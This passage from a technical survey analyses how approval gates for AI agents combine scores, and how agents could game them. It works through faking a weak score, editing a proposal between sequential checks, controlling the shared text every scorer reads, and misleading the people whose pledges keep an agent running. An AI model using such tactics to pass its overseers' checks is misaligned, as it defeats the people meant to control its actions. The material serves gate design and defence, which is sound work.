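A designer may want only some of the factors to have a veto. By the same reasoning, a factor has a veto if its weight is greater than 1 − θ. At θ = 0.5, that is more than half of the total weight, so at most one factor can have a veto. At θ = 0.8, at most four can.

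Future AGI's *Composite evals*, a documentation page for a tool that scores AI outputs, shows how easily a designer could miss this. The tool takes a weighted average by default. In the page's example, a response scores 0.9 for groundedness, with a weight of 2, and 0.7 for tone and 0.8 for completeness, each with a weight of 1. The average is 0.825, and Future AGI says one threshold on that number "gates all three checks at once". Groundedness has half the total weight and the other two have a quarter each. A zero for groundedness therefore always fails the response at any threshold above 0.5, but a zero for tone or completeness always does so only above 0.75. At a threshold of 0.7, a response with a zero for tone and perfect scores on the other two would pass.

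Voting theory has an older example of a weighted sum that gives some voters a veto and not others. A resolution of the United Nations Security Council needs nine of fifteen votes, and each of the five permanent members can block it. Rushdi and Rushdi (2023), in *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems*, write this rule as a single weighted sum, ignoring abstentions. Each permanent member has a weight of 7, each of the other ten has a weight of 1, and a resolution needs 39 of the 45 points. Without one permanent member, the rest can reach only 38. The five permanent members also need four of the other ten, because with three they reach only 38.

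However, some joint requirements can't be expressed as a weighted sum with a threshold. Rushdi and Rushdi describe a family in which a decision needs the support of at least one of two parents and at least two of three children. One winning group is the first parent with children 1 and 2, and another is the second parent with children 2 and 3. If the groups swap the first parent for child 3, one has three children and the other has two parents and one child, and both lose. The swap doesn't change the groups' combined weight, so they can't both have reached the threshold before it and both fall short after it. No weights and threshold can therefore describe this rule. A gate that requires approval from one of two managers and two of three supporting documents has the same structure, so Lavi's conclusion is correct for that gate.

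### The same condition for risk signals

Many gates add up risks instead of merits and refuse an action when the total gets too high. Zabolotnii cites an example from the documentation of TypeSafe, a company that sells AI evaluators. The gate in this example quarantines a message if the weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6, with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Suppose the evaluator gives a probability of 0.85 that a message is asking for someone's credentials. That adds 0.45 × 0.85, or about 0.38, to the total, which on its own is too low to trigger either quarantine or human review.

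Even a probability of 1 would contribute only 0.45. If both of the other hazards were certain, they would total 0.55, and the message would still get through. Zabolotnii points out that TypeSafe's separate guide to guardrails gives each hazard its own threshold, so the company evidently knows both designs.

Zabolotnii then proves when a weighted risk sum makes the same decisions as an AND rule. Call the refusal threshold τ. The proposition has four assumptions:

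- Every weight is positive, and so is τ.
- Each risk signal is either 0 or 1.
- The AND rule reads the same signals and refuses a case if any of them is 1.
- For each signal, at least one case sets off that signal and no other.

Under these assumptions, the two rules agree on every case if and only if τ is no greater than the smallest weight. A case that sets off no signal has a total of 0, which is below τ, so both rules allow it. If τ is no greater than the smallest weight, any case that sets off at least one signal has a total of at least τ, so both rules refuse it. If τ is greater than some signal's weight, a case that sets off only that signal has a total below τ, so the weighted sum allows it while the AND rule refuses it.

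In TypeSafe's example, τ would have to be 0.25 or lower. Zabolotnii tried the three weights in all six orders at 19 thresholds, and the two rules agreed on every constructed case at thresholds up to 0.25, but not at higher ones. The exact limit depends on the fourth assumption. If the signal with a weight of 0.25 only ever appeared together with another signal, the rules would agree up to 0.30.

Besanson's condition and Zabolotnii's are the same except when a score exactly equals the threshold, in which case a merit gate allows the action and a risk gate refuses it. Subtracting a risk from 1 converts it into a merit, so the weighted merits total W minus the weighted risks. Refusing when the weighted risks reach τ therefore means allowing only when the weighted merits exceed W − τ. Besanson's condition is that an action with a failed factor must not pass. The weighted merits of such an action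 total at most W − min(w), so the condition holds if W − min(w) ≤ W − τ, which simplifies to τ ≤ min(w). Expressed in merits, TypeSafe's example allows a message when its total exceeds 0.4, but protecting all three conditions would require a total above 0.75.

Zabolotnii acknowledges that the proposition doesn't extend to graded or noisy signals. With TypeSafe's weights and τ = 0.25, the credential request would score 0.38 and the gate would stop it. But a probability of 0.85 on the signal with the smallest weight would contribute only 0.21, and the message would pass. Lowering τ to 0.21 would stop that message, but also any message that scores only 0.22 on all three signals.

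### Graded responses and Besanson's exhaustive check

Besanson measured how much a weighted sum can let through when a gate has more than two possible responses. In his model, three gates check the authority, budget and data behind each purchase that an AI agent proposes. Each gate gives one of five responses, scored as 1 (admit), 0.75 (substitute better data), 0.5 (run in a reduced form), 0.25 (escalate) or 0 (block). Under the AND rule, a purchase goes ahead only if no gate escalates or blocks it. This rule admits 27 of the 125 combinations of responses and holds back the other 98.

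Besanson tried 66 sets of weights at four thresholds, for 264 settings in total. In the worst setting, the weighted sum admitted 48 of the 98 combinations that the AND rule holds back. One way to get this result is to give a single gate all the weight at a threshold of 0.5, so that the other two have no effect. Equal weights are more sensible but would help little, since the sum would still admit 45 of the 98 at the same threshold.

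The check also showed that the lemma applies only to scores of exactly 0. Of the 98 combinations, 61 include a block and 37 include only escalations. When Besanson first applied the condition to all 98, its prediction was wrong in 25 of 800 randomly generated settings, because an escalation still adds a quarter of its gate's weight.

For example, equal weights and a threshold of 0.75 satisfy the condition, since L* is 0.67, so no purchase with a block can pass. But one escalation and two admissions average exactly 0.75, so the purchase goes ahead without the review that the escalation requires. A threshold slightly above 0.75 would prevent this, but it would also falsely refuse 17 of the 27 combinations that the AND rule admits, including one in which all three gates substitute better data.

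### Why some designers keep vetoes outside the sum

A veto that depends on weights and a threshold can disappear when someone changes either. Suppose a gate averages three factors and refuses any action that scores below θ = 0.7, so a zero on any factor blocks the action. If a team adds a fourth factor and weights all four equally, L*, the highest score possible with one factor at zero, rises from 0.67 to 0.75. An action that fails one factor completely can now pass, even though the threshold hasn't changed.

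*Epi-Logic* (2026), a proposed control system for AI agents, avoids this by keeping its vetoes out of its weighted sum of seven measures. A confirmed finding on an eighth measure triggers at least a warning whatever the sum is, and a broken safety or compliance rule triggers an intervention directly. The stated reason is that inside the sum, the effect of these violations would "depend on the remaining values". This is true at lower thresholds and for many partial failures, but not for a complete failure when θ is above L*.

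*Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that checks records of what agents did against their instructions. AgentPex computes a weighted average, with weights of 3, 2 and 1 for critical, important and low-priority checks, and then caps the result at the lowest critical score. With a pass mark of 0.7, a run that scores 0.6 on a critical check therefore fails, whatever its other scores or the weights. The check on the final outcome normally has low priority, but AgentPex makes it critical if, for instance, the agent completed a booking it should have refused.

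### Rankings have no safe threshold

Besanson's condition applies to a gate that allows or refuses, and it doesn't help when someone uses the same score to choose between alternatives. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, compares programs that read invoices and bank statements. Lonkar proves that under any weighted average with at least two positive weights, one program can outscore another while doing worse on a critical measure, such as getting amounts right. For example, if the critical measure has a weight of 0.25, a program that scores 0 on it and 1 on all the others averages 0.75. This first program ranks above a second that scores 0.7 on everything, even though the first gets every amount wrong.

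Lonkar calls this compensatory masking and concludes that a score may rank systems that have already met the requirements but shouldn't decide whether they have met them. This is good advice, but the proposition is a weak argument against averages in particular. When all scores are above zero, a product can also rank a program with a worse critical score first, as when (1, 1, 0.5) outranks three scores of 0.79. Even the minimum can do this if the other program has a still lower score on something unimportant. Unlike the product and the minimum, the average can do it even when the critical score is zero.

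### What multiplication changes

If every factor is either 0 or 1, the product is 1 when all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The product therefore matches the AND rule at every threshold above 0 and up to 1, whereas a weighted sum matches it only above L*. Lonkar's own acceptance rule multiplies a pass or fail on the overall score by a pass or fail on each critical error rate, so it is an AND rule written as a product.

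With graded factors, the product is certain to refuse an action only if some factor is below θ. A weighted sum has a similar floor. When the weights add up to 1, the lowest score that the sum can accept on factor j is

1 − (1 − θ) / wⱼ

or 0 if this is negative. For the average of three factors at θ = 0.7, the floor is 0.1. To raise it to 0.5, the threshold has to rise to 0.833. The table compares three rules that all have a floor of 0.5. The last column gives the share of actions each would admit if the three factors were independent and uniformly distributed.

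| Rule | Threshold | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.833 | Refuse (0.80) | Refuse (0.80) | 2.1% |
| Product | 0.5 | Allow (0.51) | Refuse (0.49) | 3.3% |
| Minimum | 0.5 | Allow | Allow | 12.5% |

At these settings, the average is the strictest of the three rules. Any action it allows also passes the product rule, because the three factors can fall short of 1 by at most 0.5 in total, which keeps the product at 0.5 or above. The average can enforce the same minimum on each factor as the product does, but it refuses more actions.

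The advantage of multiplying is that a score of exactly zero always leads to refusal, so nobody has to check the threshold against the weights. For partial failures, the threshold matters at least as much as the choice between adding and multiplying. A product gate with θ = 0.1 allows an action that scores (1, 1, 0.1), while a gate that averages three factors with θ = 0.9 refuses any action with a factor below 0.7.

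## How people and AI agents adapt to a gate: game-theoretic models

The comparisons so far have treated an action's scores as fixed. In practice, whoever wants the action approved has a reason to raise its scores, and may be able to do so without improving the action. Game-theoretic models specify the applicant's goal and the resources needed to raise the scores, then calculate how the applicant (a person, a company or an AI agent) can pass using the fewest resources.

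### What it means to resist single-factor gaming

Single-factor gaming means raising one measured factor to pass the gate without improving what that factor stands for. If the product is P and one factor scores x, raising that factor to 1 raises the product to P/x. Faking that factor alone can therefore succeed only if P/x is at least the threshold θ, or equivalently, if x is at most P/θ.

For the supplier payment, with scores of (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) and θ = 0.5, P is 0.243 and the limit is 0.486. The authority and evidence scores are above the limit, so a perfect evidence score still left the product at 0.27, and perfect scores on both would raise it only to 0.30. The reversibility score is below the limit, so raising it to 0.62 was enough to pass. The product rule therefore resists single-factor gaming only in the sense that it stops the applicant from making up for a weak score by raising a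 strong one.

The protection is complete only when the weak factor scores below θ, as the floors in the previous section showed. An average can match that protection if its threshold is high enough. With a threshold of 0.73, an average would allow the payment once the evidence score reached 0.99, but with a threshold of 0.75, no evidence score would be enough.

The rule offers little protection if the applicant can fake the weak factor. Multiplying the factors also gives the applicant the most to gain from inflating that one. Raising reversibility by 0.01 adds 0.0081 to the payment's product, while the same rise in evidence adds 0.0027. Under an equally weighted average, both would add the same amount.

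The protection also disappears near the threshold. Scores of (0.80, 0.80, 0.78) have a product of 0.4992, so the limit P/θ is 0.998 and all three factors are below it. Raising any one of them by 0.002 passes the action. Separate cutoffs of 0.8 would refuse it until the third factor reached 0.8, however high the others were. Passing this action may do little harm, since all its scores are fairly good, but an applicant just short of θ can make up the difference with whichever score is easiest to inflate.

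### Putting a price on changing a score

Computer scientists call this kind of problem strategic classification. The decision-maker commits to a rule, and the applicant can spend effort or money to change their measured features. Passing has a fixed value, so the applicant works out the least they could spend to pass, and spends it if passing is worth more. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) gives the example of students who retake an admissions test, switch schools or choose easier classes to raise their grades.

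The best way to game a product gate can depend on how much effort it takes to fake each factor. Suppose raising the payment's reversibility score by 0.1 takes 10 units of effort, while raising either the authority or the evidence score by 0.1 takes 1. Faking reversibility alone, from 0.3 to 0.62, takes about 32 units. Raising authority and evidence to 1 takes 2 units and lowers the required reversibility score to 0.5, so faking all three factors takes 22 units in total, the least of any plan. A gate can therefore stop applicants who inflate one strong factor at a time and still reward those who inflate the strong factors along with the weak one.

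### Passing tests one after another

*Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) extended the model to several tests. Each test is a linear requirement on the applicant's features, and an applicant is qualified if their true features meet every requirement. The effort of changing features is the straight-line distance between the old values and the new ones. If all the tests happen at once, a single set of features has to pass them all, but if they happen in sequence, the applicant can change features between tests and ignore any test already passed.

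An applicant has two features, x₁ and x₂, both at 0. The first test requires 4x₂ − 3x₁ ≥ 1, and the second requires x₁ ≥ 1. The nearest point that passes both tests is (1, 1), where the boundary lines cross, at a distance of √2, or about 1.41. If the tests are applied in sequence, the applicant can move to (0, 0.25) to pass the first, then to (1, 0.25) to pass the second. The total distance is only 1.25, but the final features would fail the first test.

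Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, find the shortest route by reflecting the starting point across the first boundary line. A route from the starting point to the first line and then to the second is as long as one from the mirror image through the same point on the first line. In this example, the mirror image is at (−0.24, 0.32), which is 1.24 from the second line, so the shortest route has length 1.24, slightly less than the route above.

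The effort an applicant saves by passing the tests in sequence depends on the angle between the two boundary lines, measured inside the region that passes both tests. Here the angle is about 53 degrees. Cohen and colleagues prove that at 90 degrees or more, passing in sequence takes the same effort as passing both at once. At such angles, an applicant who makes the shortest move from the first test to the second still passes the first, so the applicant ends at a point that passes both and could have moved there directly with no more effort.

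As the angle shrinks, the saving can grow without limit. If the tests require x₁/300 + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁/300 − x₂ ≥ 1, an applicant at (0, 0) has to travel 300 units to pass both at once. If the tests are taken one after the other, the applicant can move to (0, 1) and then to (0, −1), travelling 3 units in total.

In the simplest gate, each check sets a minimum for a different factor. The boundaries then meet at 90 degrees, so running the checks in sequence doesn't make them easier to pass. Cohen and colleagues prove the same for any number of tests in which raising a feature's value never turns a pass into a fail.

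The risk arises when passing one check makes another harder to pass. One check might require full supporting detail while another requires as little customer data as possible. An agent that could edit the proposal between the two checks might pass each in turn without ever having a version that would pass both.

In this model, checks are sequential if the proposal can change between them. The Open Agent Passport checks its rules in order, but it applies them all to a single tool call, so they count as one simultaneous test. A process that approves a plan in the morning and the resulting payment in the afternoon is sequential unless both approvals are tied to the same version. A designer can prevent changes between checks by fixing the proposal before the first check and allowing only that version to run.

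### Stricter tests and their cost

Cohen and colleagues also ask how the decision-maker should respond. If each applicant can move at most a distance of τ, shifting every boundary inward by τ keeps out everyone who is unqualified. They find that with these stricter tests, testing in sequence is better for the decision-maker than testing all at once, because it admits more qualified applicants. Many qualified applicants must now fake their features to pass, and they can do so with less movement when the tests come in sequence.

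Qiu and Shan corrected an error in the proof and compared a wider range of procedures, including tests in random order. When applicants can only fake, and the decision-maker's first priority is to admit no unqualified applicants, the best sequential procedure uses stricter tests in a fixed order and does better than giving all the tests at once.

This advice depends on qualified applicants gaming the tests too, so applying it directly to AI agents would be a mistake. Suppose every factor needs a true score of 0.5 and applicants can inflate each score by 0.1. The stricter cutoffs are then 0.6, so the gate wrongly refuses an honest agent with a true score of 0.55.

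The same defense would make a product gate refuse some honest actions with high scores. If an agent can inflate each of three factors by up to 0.1, an action with true scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.617 has a true product just below 0.5 but can have an apparent product of almost 0.72. To rule out every such case, θ would have to rise from 0.5 to about 0.72. An honest action with three scores of 0.89 has a product of 0.705 and would then fail.

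### When effort goes into real improvement

Some of the changes an agent makes to pass a gate are real. An agent could make the supplier payment more reversible by arranging for the bank to hold the money for two days, or it could describe the payment as reversible without changing it. A good gate would make changing the payment more attractive than changing only the description.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a similar problem in pay. An employee divides effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If the employee cares only about the total effort required, and not how it is divided, stronger rewards for one task draw effort away from the rest. For instance, paying teachers by test scores might lead them to focus on the basic skills that the tests cover and neglect curiosity and writing. Some may also cheat. In 1989, a South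 Carolina teacher was caught giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be better than performance pay when important tasks are hard to measure.

A joint requirement protects only the factors it includes, so an agent has no reason to spend effort on anything left out. For such cases, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest also restricting what the employee may do. A gate could similarly set a fixed limit on payment size when nobody can reliably score whether a payment is in the company's interest. The comparison with employees is loose, though, because their model is about pay and limited attention, and an AI agent may have neither.

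MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse specialization*, come closer to an argument for joint requirements. They study an employer who needs several activities done together and an employee who would rather concentrate on one. The best pay scheme gives large rewards only for success in several activities, which makes the employee treat them as complements. Multiplying factors also makes them complementary, since a rise in one increases the product more when the others are high. But their pay scheme is typically nonmonotone, meaning that better results don't always bring higher pay, whereas a product never falls when a factor rises. Their result therefore supports joint requirements in general but not the product formula specifically.

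Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model the choice between honest and dishonest effort. A student has limited time and wants the highest possible grade, which depends on a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 units of progress on each. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 units on the test alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 units on the homework alone.

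Cheating improves either result faster than studying does, but the student has to cheat separately on each one. Matching the effect of one hour of studying takes 40 minutes of each kind of cheating, or 80 minutes in total, so a teacher who balances the two results well can make studying the student's best choice. If an hour of cheating added 5 units to a result, matching that hour of studying would take only 48 minutes in total, and no grading rule that rewards higher results could make the student study.

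Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a weighted sum can induce any pattern of effort that a monotone rule (one in which better results never lower the grade) can induce. This suggests that multiplication has no special power to encourage honest work. In the classroom example, if results rise in proportion to progress, a weighted sum makes studying the best choice when each result has between a third and two thirds of the weight. If the teacher instead multiplies the results, using exponents that add up to 1, the same limits apply to the exponents.

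However, the theorem is about people who want the highest score, whereas an agent facing a gate only needs to pass. Kleinberg and Raghavan leave pass/fail decisions as an open question, but their example shows why the difference matters. If the student needs 2 more units on both the test and the homework, studying takes an hour and cheating takes 80 minutes, so studying is the better choice. If the homework is already good enough and only the test falls short, studying still takes an hour but cheating takes 40 minutes, so cheating becomes the better choice.

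So a joint requirement encourages real improvement when several factors fall short and the same honest work would raise them together. When only one factor falls short, honest work loses that advantage, and the agent raises the factor in whichever way is easier. The supplier payment is close to this second case, because authority and evidence are already at 0.9. Whether the agent arranges a real hold with the bank depends mainly on how easily it could fake one.

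*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models the pass/fail case, with agents who put in enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability instead of always trying to raise their score. It also allows a wider range of costs than Kleinberg and Raghavan do, and it includes agents who don't fully understand the rule or how their actions affect the measured features.

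#### Timing and repeated decisions

Qiu and Shan show that the best order of tests also depends on whether applicants' changes are real or faked. If all the changes are real, the decision-maker should run all the tests at once and use the true requirements rather than stricter ones. Everyone who passes is then qualified, either from the start or through improvement. With a fixed sequence, an applicant might make a real change for the first test and undo it before the second.

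If simultaneous testing is impractical, a secret random order can work just as well. Each test has a one-half probability of coming first, and applicants don't learn which one did, so an applicant who prepares for one test at a time may prepare for the wrong one. Under straight-line costs, Qiu and Shan prove that everyone who passes satisfies both requirements at once if the angle between the boundaries is at least 30 degrees. At smaller angles, the requirements conflict so strongly that some applicants would still rather prepare for one order and risk facing the other.

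Qiu and Shan use banking as a real-world example. European banks report one safety ratio monthly and another quarterly, and researchers have found that these banks adjust their short-term borrowing around the end of the quarter. Large US banks report both ratios daily, and Qiu and Shan say no one has detected these banks doing the same. This fits the model, but daily reporting also leaves less time for temporary changes, so the comparison can't show that testing both ratios together explains the difference.

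The outlook is worse when applicants can choose between faking and improving. Qiu and Shan consider a case where each unit of any change costs 0.2 to fake and 0.5 to make real. Everyone fakes, although every applicant would have been better off if they had improved. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a student can be persuaded to study because studying raises two results, while each kind of cheating raises only one. In Qiu and Shan's case, faking costs less for every combination of changes, so honest work has no such advantage.

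Repeated decisions can help discourage faking. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models an agent that moves through levels, each with a harder test and a higher reward. The test at each level can promote the agent, demote it or, if the evidence is unclear, leave it where it is. Faking always takes less effort than improving, so an agent that considers only the next decision always fakes.

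Real improvement, however, partly carries over to the next round, while faking has to be repeated each time. Huang and colleagues find that if the tests get harder in small enough steps, an agent that never fakes can do better in the long run than one that never improves. With badly chosen steps, faking remains the better strategy and completely unqualified agents can reach very high levels.

This suggests that letting agents earn permissions gradually, as in Baxi's tiers, could reward honesty in a way that a gate on a single payment can't. But the agent would have to care about future permissions, and the improvement would have to last. Huang and colleagues also use only one measured feature, so their result doesn't show how to combine several.

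### When several factors share an input

Joint requirements make gaming harder partly because the applicant has to raise several scores. This protection weakens if one change can raise them all. For example, a gate might score authority, evidence and reversibility separately but base all three scores on the same written explanation. If the agent under review wrote that explanation, it controls the input to every factor.

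The product is more sensitive to such changes than the minimum or the average. If one misleading input raises each of three scores of 0.75 by 10 percent, the minimum and the average also rise by 10 percent, but the product rises by a third, from 0.42 to 0.56, and passes a threshold of θ = 0.5. Adding a fourth factor from the same source would make the gate stricter but also increase the effect of the misleading input.

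Kleinberg and Raghavan's model shows why a better formula wouldn't solve this. If an hour of cheating added 3 units to both the test and the homework, 40 minutes of cheating would replace an hour of studying. Because cheating would then raise everything the teacher measures faster than studying does, no monotone rule, whether a product, a minimum or a weighted sum, could make the student study.

The solution has to come from the gate's inputs. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) examine AI agents that gain experience and new tools after a user authorizes them. In their design, the user sets a fixed ceiling on what the agent may affect. Good performance can activate more of the permissions below the ceiling but can never raise it. Test results or a record of successful tasks may indicate reliability, but if the agent can produce the qualifying evidence itself,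 the ceiling remains the only security guarantee.

Zhang and Zhang say that a tighter guarantee needs something the agent can't produce with its current permissions, such as an outside attestation, an independently controlled evaluator or a new human approval. For the supplier payment, a delivery record taken directly from the warehouse system would qualify if the agent couldn't write to that system, but the agent's own summary of the record wouldn't. The argument is a proof about an idealized monitor that checks every protected action and that the agent can't alter, not a test of a working system.

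People can be a shared input too. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a gate through which the people affected by an AI agent decide whether it may keep running. Those affected pledge a special currency for or against the agent, and the formula weights broad support more heavily than large individual pledges. The agent may run only if an outside body has certified its operation as safe, total support reaches a minimum, and support exceeds opposition by a set margin.

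These separate conditions must all be met, but two of them, support and opposition, depend on what the same people believe about the agent. Those beliefs depend partly on the agent's past behavior, which it may choose strategically. An agent that won people over by misleading them could raise support and reduce opposition at the same time. Only the safety certificate is independent of the pledges. Chandra and colleagues call the agent's manipulation of voters the central open problem.

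To judge how hard a gate is to game, it is therefore more useful to count the separate sources an applicant would have to influence than to count the factors. Even without gaming, scoring errors are more likely to coincide when factors share a source.

### What the models assume about applicants

Most of these models assume that applicants know the rule. In Cohen and colleagues' model, applicants know every test, the order of the tests and the cost of every possible change. Keeping the rule secret may not help much. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that information leaks through the decisions themselves and that secrecy favors insiders. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* notes that agents who don't know the rule will still try to manipulate it. An AI agent that receives a reason for each refusal could learn a good deal about a gate even if its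 formula is unpublished.

It is harder to defend the assumption that the decision-maker knows how much effort applicants need to change their features. The decision-maker needs this information to decide how much stricter to make the tests, and Qiu and Shan show that even slight uncertainty requires tests strict enough for the applicant who needs the least effort. Nobody has reliable estimates for AI agents. Rewriting an explanation may take an agent almost no effort, while obtaining a real approval from a bank may be impossible. Straight-line distance is a poor measure of this effort, so the limits of 30 and 90 degrees shouldn't be read as engineering tolerances.

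Some groups of applicants also have more resources for manipulation than others, and Cohen and colleagues note that these groups get in more easily. A gate could similarly favor the agents that are best at presenting their proposals, even if their actions are no safer.

Finally, the models assume that applicants choose rationally. Kleinberg and Raghavan model agents who divide their effort optimally, and suggest studying people with biases as future work. An AI agent might miss an easy way to pass or never try to game the gate. It might also have learned in training to produce whatever passes, without weighing the drawbacks in each case. The models can identify when gaming would benefit an agent, but none of these papers measures how often real AI agents do it.

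## What measurement error and dependence between factors do to the gate

A gate can refuse an honest agent's good action because a scorer misjudged one factor. Each added requirement creates another chance of such an error, so false refusals are the main drawback of requiring several conditions jointly. Suppose each check wrongly refuses 5 percent of good actions and their errors are independent. A good action then passes five checks with a probability of 0.95⁵, or 0.77, so the gate refuses 23 percent of good actions. With ten checks, it refuses 40 percent. To keep the total at 5 percent with ten checks, each could wrongly refuse only about 0.5 percent.

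This arithmetic applies to separate cutoffs, where an action passes or fails each check individually. The gate would refuse only 5 percent of good actions if the same ones failed all five checks, and 25 percent if none failed more than one. Independence is therefore close to the worst case for false refusals.

### How errors build up in a product

The product rule gives one verdict on one number, so errors in the factors build up in that number. If the errors are small and independent, and r₁ to rₙ are their typical sizes relative to the scores, the typical relative error of the product is about

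√(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²)

If four factors are each typically off by 10 percent and their errors are independent, the product is typically off by about 20 percent. This rises to 28 percent if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, and to about 40 percent if all four errors are always in the same direction and proportion. The geometric mean of the four factors has a quarter of the product's relative error, but using it doesn't make the gate's decisions more accurate, because a threshold of 0.84 on the geometric mean refuses exactly the same actions as a threshold of 0.5 on the product.

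Measurement errors matter most near the threshold. For example, a good action might have four true scores of 0.87, with a product of 0.573, and a bad action four true scores of 0.815, with a product of 0.441. Without measurement error, a product gate with θ = 0.5 would allow the good action and refuse the bad one. Requiring each score to be at least 0.84 would do the same. The table shows how often each rule makes the wrong decision if the logarithm of each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 (roughly 10 percent), ignoring the cap at 1.

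| Mistake | Errors | Product | Separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the good action | Independent | 25% | 84% |
| Refusing the good action | Identical | 37% | 37% |
| Allowing the bad action | Independent | 27% | 2% |
| Allowing the bad action | Identical | 38% | 38% |

When the errors are independent, the product makes far fewer false refusals, because a score that is too high can offset one that is too low. The same offsetting also lets the bad action through more often.

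Separate cutoffs do poorly in the example because all four scores are close to the cutoff. If only one factor is weak, the error in a minimum rule comes almost entirely from that factor, while the product also includes the errors in the other three. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) derives this property of the minimum. It also reports that the property fails when two factors are nearly tied for lowest, where the usual ways of calculating the uncertainty become unreliable.

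Sokolov and colleagues also measured the uncertainty of a product of scores for two checks on an AI agent. An authorization gate examines each action beforehand, and a verifier later examines whether the action matched what the gate had authorized. They simulated 1,000 episodes, about half with a fault, then trained a simple statistical model for each check on 700 and tested it on the other 300. The models' combined scores for accuracy, explainability and robustness were 0.937 for the gate and 0.862 for the verifier, which multiply to 0.808. A product gate scores individual actions rather than checks, but the errors combine in the same way.

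The 95 percent confidence interval for the product ran from 0.768 to 0.847. Treating the two scores' errors as independent gave 0.773 to 0.843, which is 11 percent too narrow. This would change few verdicts, though a required score of 0.77 would look safely met under independence but uncertain once the correlation was included. In a second example, two credit-risk models tested on the same data had a correlation of 0.71, and assuming independence made the interval 24 percent too narrow. The assumption can also make an interval too wide when the errors tend to go in opposite directions.

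Sokolov and colleagues propose a third verdict for uncertain cases, which is to refer them to a person. The whole interval is above a threshold of 0.75, so the action may proceed at that threshold. A threshold of 0.80 falls inside the interval, so the case goes to a person. A product gate could do the same, but it would need an estimate of the error in each factor, which a score alone doesn't include.

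### When the product is a probability

Suppose three conditions each hold with probability 0.8. If they are independent, all three hold with probability 0.8³, or 0.512. Without independence, that probability can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. It is 0.4 if the failures never overlap, because each condition then fails in a separate 20 percent of cases, and 0.8 if the failures always coincide.

These limits are the Fréchet bounds, named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For n conditions with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that all of them hold is at least

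p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)

or 0 if this is negative, and at most the smallest of the probabilities. For the supplier payment, with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the bounds are 0.1 and 0.3. At θ = 0.5 the gate should refuse it however the conditions are related. Three scores of 0.8 are a harder case, since the product just passes at 0.512 but the true chance could be 0.4.

The bounds also give a probabilistic meaning to the other rules. The minimum rule uses the upper bound, which assumes that failures coincide as much as possible. The lower bound depends on the sum of the scores, so requiring it to reach 0.5 with three factors means requiring an average score of at least 0.833. A designer who wants the joint probability to reach θ under any form of dependence should therefore add the scores instead of multiplying them, and set a high threshold. The product lies between the two bounds and equals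 the joint probability when the conditions are independent.

Multiplication can also be exact for dependent conditions, if each score assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The chance that authority and evidence both hold equals the chance that authority holds times the chance that evidence holds given that authority does. But a scorer would have to estimate that second probability directly, and most scorers judge each factor on its own.

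### Checks that miss the same fault

Positive dependence between factors makes their errors overlap, which reduces the gate's false refusals but increases its false admissions. Suppose three checks each miss 10 percent of a certain kind of fault. Multiplying the miss rates gives 0.1 percent as the share of these faults that gets past all three, but if the checks always miss the same faults, the share is 10 percent.

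Reliability engineers call a single cause that disables several safeguards a common-cause failure. They often model it with a beta factor, the share of each component's failures that affects all the redundant components at once. Suppose three checks each miss 10 percent of faults, and a tenth of each check's misses come from a shared cause. That cause alone lets 1 percent of faults past all three checks. Adding the faults that all three miss independently brings the total to about 1.07 percent, nearly eleven times the 0.1 percent obtained by multiplying the three miss rates. A fourth check with the same weakness would reduce the total only to about 1.01 percent.

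A shared cause could be a language model that scores every factor, or a database that all the checks read, such as supplier records in which a fraudster has changed the bank details. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that the failures of whole institutions may also become correlated if the institutions depend on shared models, infrastructure or decision pipelines. It also warns that multiplying risk factors such as capability, autonomy and access in every case would hide differences between the ways harm can occur. The paper's analysis is conceptual and doesn't estimate how strong such correlations are.

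Putting checks in separate layers helps only if the layers use different information. In the simulation by Sokolov and colleagues, the authorization gate and the verifier ran at different times and neither received the other's verdict, but both used the same request and mandate. The correlation between their scores was 0.31. This measures how the two estimates varied together when the researchers resampled the test episodes, not how often both checks missed the same fault.

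To measure that rate, a tester could plant faults and count how many get past every check. In the example above, 1,000 planted faults should produce about one such miss if the checks are independent and about eleven if they share the weakness. Even a test with no joint misses wouldn't prove a rate of 0.1 percent, because a true rate of 0.3 percent would also produce none about one time in twenty. The planted faults would have to include ones the checks' designers hadn't thought of, because shared assumptions cause the most joint misses there.

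### Evidence from examinations

Examination boards have long had to choose between requiring a pass in every part and requiring a sufficient average. Their studies compare separate cutoffs with a weighted sum and do not test the product, but they cover in detail both kinds of wrong decision that a gate can make. Failing a competent student corresponds to a false refusal, and passing an unqualified one to a false admission.

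Nobody can observe a student's true ability, so most of these studies estimate it. *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions* (Douglas, 2007) fits a statistical model to real scores, simulates true scores and the scores students might get with measurement error, and counts how often the two lead to different decisions. In Douglas's simulations, adding the scores worked well under almost all conditions. *Estimating Classification Accuracy for Complex Decision Rules Based on Multiple Scores* (Douglas and Mislevy, 2010) applies the method to people taking the GED, the American high-school equivalency tests, and finds that the rule for combining scores can greatly affect accuracy.

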